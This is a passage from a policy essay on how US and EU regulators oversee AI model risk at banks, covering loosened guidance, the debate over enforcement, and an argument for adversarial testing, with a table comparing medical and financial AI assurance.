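Supporters of the US approach say that the old guidance had become too rigid. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports complaints that examiners and banks applied it more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. These banks could spend money documenting models that posed little risk and validating them every year. People familiar with the regulators' thinking told Reuters that AI was advancing faster than agencies could write rules, so detailed guidance could soon be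 out of date.

The FDIC is considering applying similar reasoning when it examines banks' information technology. It has asked how examiners can distinguish careless adoption of new technology from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

Critics mostly accept that rules for older statistical models fit language models badly. They object, in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. That opinion piece predates the OCC's November framework, which fills part of the gap. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must deal with the risks whether or not regulators tell them how. The agencies said in April that they would soon seek public comment on banks'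 use of AI, so they may add more.

Enforcement is also disputed. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism. She warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The agencies had tightened the standard for such criticism to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of paperwork.

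There is a strong case for flexibility in choosing attacks. A rule that listed particular attacks would encourage banks to test against old ones, and defences that stop old attacks often fail against new ones. Regulators could still advise banks to describe who would want to fool each important model, test it with attacks adapted to its defences and report the result to the examiner. That would be no more prescriptive than the existing advice on outcomes analysis, which also lets banks choose their methods and thresholds. The OCC has already gone some way towards this for agents, so the need for flexibility is a weak reason to give no similar advice for conventional fraud and credit models.

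### Assurance in the two sectors

| | Medical AI | Financial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a model before use | The FDA for most US diagnostic models, and usually a notified body in the EU | The bank, or someone it hires |
| Who checks later | The manufacturer, with a new review for some significant changes | The bank, with examiners looking at a selection of models |
| What the rules say about attacks | US law requires a plan for security weaknesses; the EU will require protection against manipulated inputs from August 2, 2028 | US guidance on conventional models says nothing; the OCC's framework for agents includes attack tests; EU duties for credit scoring start on December 2, 2027 |
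| Important gaps | General-purpose chatbots that people use for medical advice | Fraud detectors and identity checks under the EU AI Act; smaller banks under US model guidance |
| Maximum attack success rate | None | None |
| What outsiders can see | A public summary of accuracy tests for most FDA-authorised devices | Very little, because examination findings are confidential |
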